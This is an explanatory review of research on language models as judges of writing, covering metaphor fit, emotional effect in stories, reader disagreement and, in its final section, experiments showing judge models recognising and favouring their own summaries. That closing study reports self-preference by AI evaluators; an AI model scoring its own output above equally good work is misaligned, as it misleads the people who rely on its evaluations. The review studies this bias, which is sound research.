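The passage scores three out of three for fit, two out of three for context, and one out of two for the transitions between images. The worst fault is probably the tide with roots, which a judge would miss if it looked at the images one at a time. Not every reader would see it as a fault, because "put down roots" is so common that some people no longer picture a plant.

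*Mixing Metaphors* (1999) argued that research had neglected mixed metaphors, partly because people dismissed them as bad style. It also pointed out that they are harder to understand than single metaphors, since the reader has to reason about several sources. Most of the evidence on language models still concerns single metaphors, often only two words long.

### Eight models and 300 two-word metaphors

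The most detailed evidence on fit comes from psycholinguistics, where researchers need ratings of many metaphors to choose material for their experiments. *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence* (Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg, 2026) compared eight language models' ratings of 300 English expressions, such as "sharp mind", with ratings from 164 native English speakers collected in *Metaphors in context and in isolation* (Pissani and de Almeida, 2026). Most of the expressions came from conversation and the media, but 25 were novel, mostly adapted from poetry, such as "unkempt afternoon".

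The raters judged five properties. Familiarity is how often they had heard or read the expression. Aptness is how well the source captures important features of the target, such as whether "sharp" in "sharp mind" conveys something important about a mind. Concreteness is how far the senses can perceive what the source conveys. "Cloud nine", which conveys extreme happiness, scored only 2.00 out of 7 for concreteness. Metaphoricity is how figurative the expression seems, with "couch potato" at 6.32 and "fan brush" at 1.48. Constituency indicates which word carries the metaphor, from −3 for the first word ("brilliant student") to 3 for the second ("early bird").

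The models were open-weight, with 15 to 685 billion parameters, and included Llama 3.3, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. By December 2026 all of them were more than a year old. Pissani and colleagues gave each model one item at a time, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. They ran every item three times with different random seeds and averaged the ratings.

They measured the consistency of the three runs with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), here in the form

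ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / MS_items,

where MS_items measures how much the items' average ratings differ and MS_error measures the disagreement that remains between runs. A value of 1 means that the runs differ by at most a constant amount. On the full set of 300 expressions, the models' ICCs for aptness were between 0.78 and 0.99, and only one of their ICCs on any of the five properties fell below 0.75. Several models had higher ICCs than the human raters. The comparison flatters the models, though, because their ICC shows how well one model agrees with itself, while the human ICC shows how well different people agree with each other.

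Agreement with people was much lower. The table gives Spearman correlations between each model's average ratings and the average human ratings. These correlations compare only the order of the items. The familiarity and aptness ratings are for expressions shown in a sentence.

| Dimension | ICC of human ratings | Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
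| Metaphoricity | 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Concreteness | 0.87 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Aptness | 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Constituency | 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.81 |

People agree less about aptness than about familiarity, but this explains only a little of the gap between the two correlations. A rater who knew the true aptness of every item would correlate at only about √0.78 ≈ 0.88 with the noisy human averages. Dividing by that ceiling raises the best aptness correlation from 0.46 to 0.52, and dividing by familiarity's own ceiling raises the best familiarity correlation from 0.77 to 0.82.

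Showing the metaphor in a sentence didn't consistently help either. Without the sentence, the aptness correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.47. But all the sentences supported the metaphor, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice an image in the wrong place, like the cheerful kettle.

### Word co-occurrence and aptness

Pissani and colleagues attribute the pattern to what models learn from text. "Sharp" appears next to "mind" many times in a model's training text, which is enough for the model to estimate how familiar the expression is. They think metaphoricity works similarly, because the rater can judge the expression as a whole. Judging aptness requires separating the source from the target and working out what the source conveys about the target.

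If they are right, a judge's aptness scores may mostly reflect how common an image is. The human data make this hard to rule out, because people's familiarity and aptness ratings correlate at 0.75. Models' familiarity ratings typically correlate at about 0.7 with people's. If a model gave those ratings in place of aptness ratings, and its errors were unrelated to aptness, they would correlate with human aptness ratings at about 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53. That is higher than any of the eight models achieved when asked about aptness. The calculation is rough and doesn't prove that the models were rating familiarity, but it means that their modest success on aptness is no evidence that they could judge it. A judge that rated familiarity would probably score "a broken heart" above "an unkempt afternoon", however well the second image worked.

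The constituency results fit this explanation less well. Finding the word that carries the metaphor also requires separating source from target, yet four of the eight models reached correlations of 0.78 to 0.81, higher than their familiarity correlations. All four reason at length before they answer. Mistral Small and Apertus, which don't, scored 0.07 and 0.05. Reasoning apparently lets a model separate a metaphor's source from its target, but none of the four scored above 0.47 on aptness, perhaps because identifying the metaphorical word is easier than judging whether the metaphor is good.

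In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested word associations more directly by asking seven models for twenty literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. If the two lists shared a word, the item scored 100%. Otherwise, its score was the highest similarity between a word in one list and a word in the other. The averages were between 73% and 82%, so adding the sentence often left at least some of the associations unchanged. High scores are easy to get on this test, since one shared word in twenty is enough for 100%, and the right answer may well be the same with or without the sentence.

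One example is more telling than the averages. A sentence said that some monks "had the honor of a lawyer", meaning that they had little honor. A model interpreted this as saying that they "had the privilege of legal representation", which resembles what people often write about lawyers but misses the point of the comparison.

Pissani and colleagues examined 24 of the 300 metaphors separately because another experiment had used them. On these, the aptness correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.29 and averaged about zero. Three models had an ICC of 0 for aptness, which the researchers attributed to the models giving every item the same rating, although there must have been some variation, or the correlations with human ratings would be undefined. The ICC formula needs differences between items, so it doesn't capture the consistency of a judge that rates everything 6. With so few items, the individual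 correlations are unreliable. Still, anyone comparing competent writers will face the same problem, because most of their metaphors will be reasonably apt and the judge will have to detect small differences.

An earlier study got much better results on a similar question. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three OpenAI models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors. People had rated 48 of the English ones, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", for comprehensibility, defined as how suitable or natural the expression is. The models' comprehensibility ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for familiarity in English. The human comprehensibility ratings weren't online before the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized them from the internet.

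The definition doesn't separate aptness from familiarity, since "suitable" is close to "apt" but "natural" is closer to "familiar". The 48 metaphors may also have varied more in quality than the two-word ones. The two studies don't settle how well models rate fit, and the answer may depend heavily on which metaphors are tested and how the question defines fit.

Mangiaterra and colleagues also averaged the model's three most likely ratings, weighted by probability, instead of using only the rating it gave. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1, for an average of 2.158. This method could help any judge whose scores bunch together, because two metaphors that both get a 2 can still have different averages.

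A judge with a proper rubric may do better on longer comparisons. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored the quality of analogies written by three smaller models, and 15 people scored the same 90 items with the same rubric. The judge's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.66. The human scores correlated only half as strongly with the judge's marks for fluency or for following instructions, so the judge's analogy scores reflected more than good prose. But the analogies came from three experimental conditions that differed in quality, which may account for some of the correlation.

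### Novelty and fit in a passage

Judging the second kind of coherence, whether an image suits its context, requires at least a paragraph of text. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words. In the main study, half of the passages came from New Yorker fiction and half from two open models. A small follow-up added GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 annotations, recording whether each marked expression made sense by itself, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel.

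Fit in context here covers any awkward or illogical phrase, not just metaphors, but some of the faults are metaphorical. GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and the open model OLMo-2 wrote "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust". Both phrases failed. One writer called the second a mixed metaphor because weaving uses physical threads. Others might reply that thread and weaving belong to the same image.

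Saakyan and colleagues then had language models find the expressions that at least one writer had marked as novel, or as not fitting. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's picks that a writer had marked) and recall R (the share of the writers' picks that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 at identifying novel expressions, compared with 10 for random picks. At identifying expressions that didn't fit, it scored 13.5, compared with 2 for random picks. The other judges, which included Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did about as well, and none reached 20 on fit. The judges found some real problems, but they and the writers mostly flagged different expressions.

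The writers may not have matched each other much better. The reported kappa for fit, 0.72, is a "free-marginal" kappa, which sets chance agreement on a yes/no label at 0.5 regardless of how often raters use each answer. It corresponds to raw agreement of 0.86. The writers marked only about 8% of expressions as not fitting, and two people who did so at random would agree 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85 of the time, which would put Cohen's kappa at only about 0.05. Saakyan and colleagues had a fair reason to avoid the ordinary kappa, since it is unreliable when one label is rare. But on these averages, when one writer marked an expression as not fitting, a second writer did so only about one time in eight, so no judge could match these labels closely.

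A further test avoids this problem by measuring whether the judge's marks predict which of two passages a reader prefers. GPT-5 counted the novel and the ill-fitting expressions in pairs of passages imitating famous authors, one written by a trained writer and the other by a language model. Three expert writers had chosen the better passage in each pair. Higher novelty scores predicted the experts' choices (odds ratio 1.88). Each one-unit advantage in novelty multiplied a passage's odds of being chosen by 1.88, which would raise an even chance to 65%. The fit scores did not significantly predict the choices (p = 0.83).

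Even the novelty result may partly reflect human authorship. The writers in the main study judged human expressions creative more often than those of models, so GPT-5's novelty count could be higher for human texts, which the experts may have preferred for reasons other than novelty.

The fit scores did predict the preferences of ordinary users on a public comparison site. Each one-unit increase in ill-fitting expressions reduced a passage's odds of winning by 23%, while novelty had a weaker effect than it did among the experts. GPT-5 was therefore measuring something that many readers dislike but that didn't guide expert writers' choices. Which result matters more depends on whose judgement the judge model is supposed to reproduce.

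### Detecting a metaphor and rating its feeling

Much of the research on models and metaphor concerns detection, meaning whether a sentence contains a metaphor at all. This is a simpler question than whether the metaphor works, but small models can be surprisingly sensitive to how someone asks it. 王, 林 and 上垣外 (2026), in *メタファー判断における LLM-as-a-Judge の安定性分析* ("Analysing the stability of LLM-as-a-judge in metaphor judgement"), used three wordings with the same meaning:

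1. "Is the following sentence metaphorical?"
2. "Does the following sentence contain a metaphor?"
3. "Is a metaphor used in the following sentence?"

For each of 1,639 English sentences, 410 of them metaphorical, they put every question to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They set the temperature to 0, so sampling added no randomness.

| Model | Accuracy, wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Same verdict under two wordings |
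|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 87% to 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.2% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 87% to 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.6% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 56% to 87% |

Mistral's accuracy doubled between the first wording and the third. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, but its verdicts on 13.5% of the sentences differed between the first two wordings. The gains and losses canceled out, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have thought the wording made no difference to Llama's verdicts.

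None of these accuracies is impressive, because a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time. Llama's accuracy rose from 50% on the sentences people were least confident about to 95% on those they were certain about. This is little evidence that Llama and people find the same sentences difficult, because always answering "no" would give 44% on the first group and 93% on the second, which was nearly all literal.

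These models date from 2024 and are far smaller than a typical judge, so a current frontier model may well be more consistent. Trying two or three wordings on a sample of the texts is a quick way to check.

Detection can also improve for the wrong reason. Ye and colleagues replaced metaphorical words with near-synonyms of the wrong part of speech, turning "The council appealed" into "The council complainant". All seven models then detected more metaphors, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 29% to 46%. The models seem to treat odd wording as a sign of metaphor. This may help them detect the tide with roots, but they could do so without judging whether it is a mistake.

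Models do best at rating a metaphor's valence, or how positive or negative it feels. In *Capturing the Affective Side of a Metaphor*, Guolo, Martinelli and colleagues had GPT-4o rate German and Italian metaphors from 1 ("very negative") to 7 ("very positive"). For the 996 Italian metaphors, they compared GPT-4o with a sentiment classifier and an average of the valences of the two main words. The classifier's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.60, and at 0.70 for literary metaphors. The word average did worse, and GPT-4o did significantly better than either. A metaphor's valence therefore depends on more than the valences of its individual words, and a model that processes the whole phrase can detect it.

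Newer models gave similar results on metaphors that people had made up for AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a psychology student who rated 100 such metaphors for valence and warmth. The models' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen item with the quality higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Each metaphor came with its author's explanation, which made the task easier. Only one person rated the metaphors, so we can't tell how far people would agree.

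A judge that rates valence well doesn't necessarily rate coherence well. In the workshop passage, the tide and root metaphors are both sad, and a judge could rate the feeling of each correctly without noticing that they don't fit together.

### Metaphors across a whole text

No published study appears to test directly whether a judge model and human readers agree on the coherence of metaphors across a whole text. Saakyan and colleagues come closest, but they scored individual expressions and counted every kind of awkwardness. Ye and colleagues say that their results on word associations don't extend to metaphors that run through a text.

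According to *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025), researchers usually had models label single words in isolated sentences, partly because older models couldn't take in a whole text at once. Current models can, but the existing human-labeled datasets still consist mostly of short items.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. A researcher could collect passages in which one image runs through several sentences, then write a second version of each that replaces one part of the image with an equally apt one from another source. In the workshop passage, "By noon the tide had reached the rafters" would become "By noon the tide had put down roots". Human readers and the judge would choose which version holds together better, with the order varied to control for position bias. Both versions would contain good individual images, so a judge couldn't succeed by rating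 each image separately. It might still succeed by detecting unusual word pairs such as "tide" and "roots", so the researcher would also need some passages with equally unusual pairs that readers accept.

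## Judging emotional effect in short stories

A judge model can name the emotion a text expresses or rate how strongly the text moves a reader. If the workshop passage ended with "She missed him terribly, and the tears would not stop", readers would recognise grief, but many would be less moved than they are when the woman quietly sorts screws into jars. Judges are fairly good at naming emotions but have done much worse at predicting which story people will find more moving, partly because people disagree about it.

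### Naming the emotion

*ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models convey something without stating it. In the emotion task, a candidate model writes a poem that conveys sadness, love, peace, joy, courage, surprise or hate without using the word. The judge isn't told the assigned emotion and picks one from the same list. Other tasks cover tone, genre, formality and traits of the author, such as age.

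To choose a judge, Tint and colleagues had students answer 814 questions of this kind about human-written texts, then gave the same texts to five models. GPT-4o gave the students' most common answer 92% of the time, GPT-4.1 87%, and three smaller open models 72% to 85%. The researchers chose the model closest to people over the one that found the most correct labels, because a judge more perceptive than people would credit candidates for signals that readers miss. The 92% covers eleven tasks, so GPT-4o's figure for emotion alone could be higher or lower. Many of the human answers came from a single student.

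The candidate's score depends on how much the judge's guess ŝ reveals about the intended emotion s:

I(s; ŝ) = Σ p(s, ŝ) log₂ [p(s | ŝ) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over every combination of intended emotion and guess. This quantity, the mutual information, is measured in bits. With two equally common labels, a judge that is right 80% of the time gets only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Dividing by the total information in the labels gives a score from 0 to 1.

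On poems by human authors, the students' guesses scored 0.24 and GPT-4o's scored 0.23. On poems GPT-4o had written, its guesses scored about 0.76. Some of this gap arises because the models' prompt specified which emotion to convey and which six to avoid, while the poets had no such list. GPT-4o also had the advantage of judging its own work.

One of its poems about joy contains the line "My heart bursts with radiant sunshine and glittering laughter spilling through every pore". The line clearly expresses joy, but that doesn't make it moving. Tint and colleagues suspect that such text may be too expressive to seem natural, though they didn't ask readers.

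### A judge for psychological depth

Rating a story's effect on readers needs a different rubric. Harel-Canada and colleagues published one in 2024, the Psychological Depth Scale, which has five dimensions. In plain terms, they are:

- Authenticity: whether the thoughts and feelings in the story ring true.
- Emotion provocation: how strongly the story stirs the reader's own feelings.
- Empathy: how far the reader feels with the characters.
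- Engagement: how well the story holds the reader's attention.
- Narrative complexity: how rich and layered the plot and characters are.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes how researchers built a judge for this scale, checked it against human ratings and used it on new stories. They started with 97 stories that people had already rated and set aside a fifth as worked examples for the judge's prompt. They used the rest, about 78 stories, to compare six set-ups, which were based on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 and had five to ten worked examples each.

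No set-up was best on every dimension, so the researchers combined five of them, scoring each dimension with the set-up whose scores had correlated best with people's. These correlations ranged from 0.56 for engagement to 0.70 for empathy and emotion provocation. The combined judge reached a correlation of 0.646, compared with about 0.51 for the GPT-4o judge that Harel-Canada and colleagues had used without worked examples.

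The 0.646 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured it on the same stories they had used to pick the set-ups, and a set-up can come out best of six partly by luck. The inflation is probably small, since each of the six averaged between 0.56 and 0.61 on its own. Many teams would have gone ahead with a judge like this.

### Sixty pairs of stories and seven readers

The new stories came from 20 premises, such as a dragon that kidnaps a maid by mistake. For each premise, the researchers paired a story by DeepSeek-R1 with one by DeepSeek-V3. They also paired each of two GPT-5 stories, written at different levels of reasoning effort, with GPT-4o's. R1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which work through a task at length before they answer. This made 60 pairs, with each story 400 to 600 words long.

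Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read the stories in pairs, without knowing which model had written which. For each pair, they chose the better story on the five dimensions separately and then overall, and they could not call a tie. The judge scored each story on its own from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the higher-scoring story in a pair as the judge's choice.

The judge gave the reasoning model's story a higher average score over the five dimensions in 59 of the 60 pairs. The readers gave the reasoning model's stories 55.2% of their overall votes. The table shows how often the judge and the readers each favoured the reasoning model, with the judge's ties counted as half, and how much the readers agreed with one another.

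| Dimension | Judge, all pairs | Readers, GPT-5 over GPT-4o | Readers, R1 over V3 | Readers' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 85.0% | 53.9% | 47.9% | 0.037 |
| Emotion provocation | 94.2% | 66.8% | 61.4% | 0.082 |
| Empathy | 87.5% | 68.9% | 52.9% | 0.185 |
| Engagement | 95.8% | 61.8% | 39.3% | 0.061 |
| Narrative complexity | 82.5% | 53.9% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Overall | 98.3% | 61.4% | 42.9% | 0.038 |

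The readers modestly preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, mostly for empathy and emotion provocation. They leaned toward DeepSeek V3 over R1, although the 95% confidence interval for R1's share (33.7% to 50.9%) just includes an even split. The judge, by contrast, chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. Readers favored R1's stories on emotion provocation but V3's on engagement and overall, so stories that stir more feeling are not always better liked.

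The figure "59 of 60" makes the judge's verdict look stronger than its scores. R1's average lead was only 0.21 points on the five-point scale, and GPT-5's was about 0.5. Counting any lead as a win makes a slight but steady tendency look nearly unanimous. Average scores would have given a milder picture, but it would still have been wrong about the DeepSeek models if the readers are the standard.

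The disagreement was greatest over one pair of stories, written for the premise "Hide something from your reader until the very end." In GPT-5's story, a narrator watches a woman pack up her childhood home, and the last sentence reveals that the narrator is the house. In GPT-4o's story, a girl called Lucy carries a photograph of her brother through an ordinary morning, and the reader only later learns that he is dead and that it is his birthday.

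All seven readers chose Lucy's story for empathy and six chose it for emotion provocation, though five found the house story more engaging. One reader who preferred Lucy's story called it "a bit on the nose". The judge gave the house story 5.00 for empathy and Lucy's story 4.90. Both scores were so close to the maximum that they left almost no room to show the difference in empathy that every reader felt.

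### Why the validation gave no warning

The judge's scores correlated with some surface features of the prose. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores for engagement (a correlation of −0.70 with average sentence length), and stories with a more varied vocabulary got slightly lower scores on most dimensions. GPT-5 wrote shorter sentences than GPT-4o, which may partly explain why the judge scored it higher.

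Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the judge favoured R1 over V3 even though their sentences were almost the same length. Favouring short sentences isn't clearly a mistake, either. Readers also tended to choose GPT-5 more when its sentences were shorter relative to GPT-4o's (a correlation of −0.55), perhaps because short sentences accompany something else that people like. Rescoring a story after only joining up its sentences would show whether the judge responds to length itself.

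All five set-ups in the combined judge favoured the reasoning model, in 77.5% to 96.3% of comparisons. They agreed with one another far more than the readers agreed with each other. That agreement would have reassured someone who ran several judges as a safeguard, as with the judges of legal reasoning that agreed among themselves but not with the annotators. The five set-ups were also less independent than they look, since three of them used Llama 3.1.

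The researchers present the study as an audit of one judge. It can't isolate the cause of the failure because the stories and readers were both new, and the task had changed from rating a story from 1 to 5 to choosing the better of two. If the seven readers had also rated some of the original 97 stories, the researchers could have separated the effect of new readers from that of new stories. The study was also limited because all the readers came from one university, each model wrote only one story per premise in each condition, and readers had to choose a story even when they had no preference.

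Whatever the cause was, it is still worth having people rate a sample of new material before trusting a judge model to score it. A correlation from older stories, written by weaker models, isn't a substitute.

### What a judge should predict when readers disagree

The readers' Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 over the six questions. Harel-Canada and colleagues had reported about 0.72 with the same scale. Their stories included human writing and the output of 2023 models, so raters had large differences in quality to agree on. Alpha falls when the items are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful.

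Low agreement limits how well any judge can do. Suppose a share p of all readers would choose the first story in a pair. Two random readers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

On the overall question, the seven readers agreed 51.9% of the time. The average of (p − ½)² is then about 0.0095, so p was typically about 0.1 away from an even split. A judge that always picked the majority view would match a random reader at most about 60% of the time. The actual judge matched about 55% of the overall votes, only about five points short of that limit. The comparison is loose, because the judge's average over five dimensions isn't quite an answer to the readers' overall question.

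Taking the majority of the seven votes as the correct answer wouldn't help much. If seven people voted by coin toss, the majority would still average 4.6 votes, so a 4–3 or 5–2 result is weak evidence of what other readers would choose.

It makes more sense to ask the judge what share of readers will prefer each story. A researcher can then score the forecast by its squared error, which is largest when a confident forecast is wrong. Readers chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o in 61.4% of their overall votes. A judge that was certain of GPT-5 every time would have an average squared error of 0.386 per vote, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Always saying 61.4% would be only slightly better, at 0.237. The judge's scores weren't probabilities, so a researcher would first have to use human votes to work out what share of readers a half-point lead corresponds to.

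A judge model could also try to predict the choices of a particular kind of reader. One of the seven readers chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, and another only 36.7%. On a story about a neglected shrine, one reader chose the version that was "straightforward", while another chose the version in which the worshipper's death seemed "more profound". Both reasons are sensible, and averaging the two readers' choices would not represent either reader.

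The researchers see signs of stable differences in taste. For example, two readers' overall choices followed their views on engagement and authenticity more than on the other dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because readers who like a story for any reason may choose it on most questions. No reader judged the same pair twice, so the study can't separate lasting taste from a passing mood. Asking readers to judge ten of the pairs again a week later would have helped.

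### Pairs that people could tell apart

If disagreement among readers were the only problem, judges should do well on pairs where people see a clear difference. WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of this kind. The researchers removed texts with factual or grammatical errors, and annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if the scores were at least one point apart and at least two of three annotators favoured the same text. The second condition is less strict than it sounds, because two of the three will always favour the same text unless someone gives both texts the same score.

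Fourteen judge models from 2025 chose the annotators' preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, but results varied widely by model. On the 1,200 English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. With 600 Chinese pairs, 42% is too low to result from guessing, so o3's choices apparently went against the annotators' preferences systematically.

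Results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of the English poem pairs and 34.8% of the script pairs. But these percentages imply only about 25 and 23 pairs, so some of this variation is chance.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained specifically to compare texts and to reason before it decides, chose the preferred text in 81.8% of the English pairs, so the labels were not random. The model may have relied partly on surface features such as length. The researchers say they matched the texts for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Either way, the pairs contained information that general-purpose judges didn't use, or used in the wrong direction.

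Newer judges don't seem to have solved this. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran later models on 263 pairs sampled from the same dataset, showing each pair in both orders, and tested whether a rubric helped.

| Judge | Accuracy without a rubric | Accuracy with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% |
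| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so most differences between neighbouring models are too small to mean much. The best result came from an open model with 32 billion parameters, which was not the most capable model tested. The rubric made a visible difference only for GPT-5.2. By December 2026 none of these was a current frontier model, and a newer one could do better. But these results are no reason to expect that general ability alone will bring a judge model's ratings closer to people's.

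### Scores near the top of the scale

A judge model can rank texts well and still give all of them scores that are too high. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, using replies to people seeking psychological support. Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, covers 1,000 conversations with ten replies each, one from a human source and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, some affective, such as empathy, and others cognitive, such as guidance (offering clear next steps).

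The researchers averaged each candidate model's scores over all the conversations and then calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation. The consistency version ignores any constant difference between judge and experts. The version for absolute agreement penalises it:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1)MS_error + k(MS_judges − MS_error)/n).

Here n is the number of candidate models, k is the number of raters, and MS_judges measures how much the raters' average scores differ. The consistency version leaves out the last term of the denominator. Suppose the experts give three models 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and the judge gives them 3.7, 4.2 and 4.7. Consistency is 1, but absolute agreement is about 0.51.

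For empathy, the judges' consistency with the experts (0.84 to 0.91) was again higher than their absolute agreement (0.29 to 0.50), because they scored empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points too high. Guidance had similar consistency (0.85 to 0.95) and mostly better absolute agreement (0.48 to 0.84). The empathy estimates are also uncertain because there were only nine models to rank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency of 0.91, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

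Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are more reliable on cognitive attributes than on affective ones, but consistency was worst for relevance and safety, which they also class as cognitive. The low consistency for safety may be because the experts gave nearly every model a high score.

The constant excess of 0.7 points is easy to subtract, but based on the published errors on individual replies, the judges' empathy scores would still typically differ from the experts' by almost 0.9 points. Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes most of that error, so these judges could help decide which model is more empathetic in general. They would be a poor guide to whether a particular reply is empathetic. Empathy here also means the warmth that a reply expresses, so scoring it is closer to naming an emotion in a text than to being moved by the text.

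For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi collected 100 short stories by Reddit users and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions of creativity. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated each dimension in a separate request. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and for five other dimensions, including originality and value, whose definition covers emotional engagement, so a researcher couldn't use those scores to compare the five models.

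Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased toward AI stories, while people saw little difference. This is a fair description of the authenticity scores, where the judge rated AI stories 0.55 points higher than human ones and people rated them 0.23 points higher. For overall creativity, though, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.10 points for the judge and 0.11 for people. Only the judge's gap was statistically significant, because its scores varied so little. The ceiling may hide a larger preference, but the creativity scores alone don't show one.

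The judge's rankings of the human-written stories agreed only weakly with people's, with Kendall correlations from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration (the amount of detail and development). Each story had only about two human ratings, so even an excellent judge would have had trouble matching them. The study also used only one judge model, from 2024, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

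### A better result on poetry

Forcing a judge to spread out its scores can help a lot. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o sort 90 poems by source. The poems came from the magazine *Poetry*, less prestigious magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and an amateur forum where the chosen poems had received no praise.

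When the judges scored one poem at a time, their answers correlated with the true category at 0.57 and 0.62. They then scored 15 poems at once, with instructions to use the whole scale from 1 to 5 and return a ranked list. Averaged over 100 such sets, the correlations for quality rose to 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. In an earlier study of the same poems, non-expert readers' quality ratings correlated with the true category at −0.33, so they tended to rate the amateur poems higher.

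This is a strong result for two models from 2024, and it shows that judge models can recognise some differences in literary quality that untrained readers miss or don't value. However, the differences were large, and some of the magazine poems may have been in the models' training data. The models were also scored against where each poem was published, not its effect on a reader. If the non-experts liked the amateur poems because those poems moved them, a judge that agreed with *Poetry*'s editors would be wrong about what moved those readers.

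The judges' scores on separate criteria are less convincing. Two prompts used opposite criteria, how different a poem was from other poems and how similar it was to them, so a poem that ranked high on one should have ranked low on the other. Claude ranked the poems from *Poetry* highest on both, with average scores of 10.8 and 11.2 out of 15, compared with 4.3 and 4.1 for the amateur poems. It seems to have ranked the poems by general quality both times, and it might well have produced much the same list if asked which poems were most moving.

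## Experiments on whether models favour their own text

A judge model shows self-preference if it scores its own text higher than equally good text by others. This is hard to measure because a strong model's text often deserves the higher score. Experiments in 2024 found that models rated their own text highly, but could not show how much of this was bias. Later experiments that control for text quality mostly find smaller effects, and some judges underrate their own text.

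### Recognising one's own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the model had written. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair.

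The models tended to prefer their own summaries, especially over summaries written by people. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2's results are less informative because it reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the summaries swapped places.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries also rose, roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them, although the training had not involved judging which summary was better. Training on articles from one news collection had the same effect on articles from another.

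Panickssery and colleagues checked some other explanations. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before retraining, which counts against the explanation that retraining improved the models' writing. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. This result is ambiguous because the relationship may come from something that all the training had in common. For example, training made the models more confident in their choices, and added confidence can raise an average preference that is already above 50% without changing which summary a model prefers.

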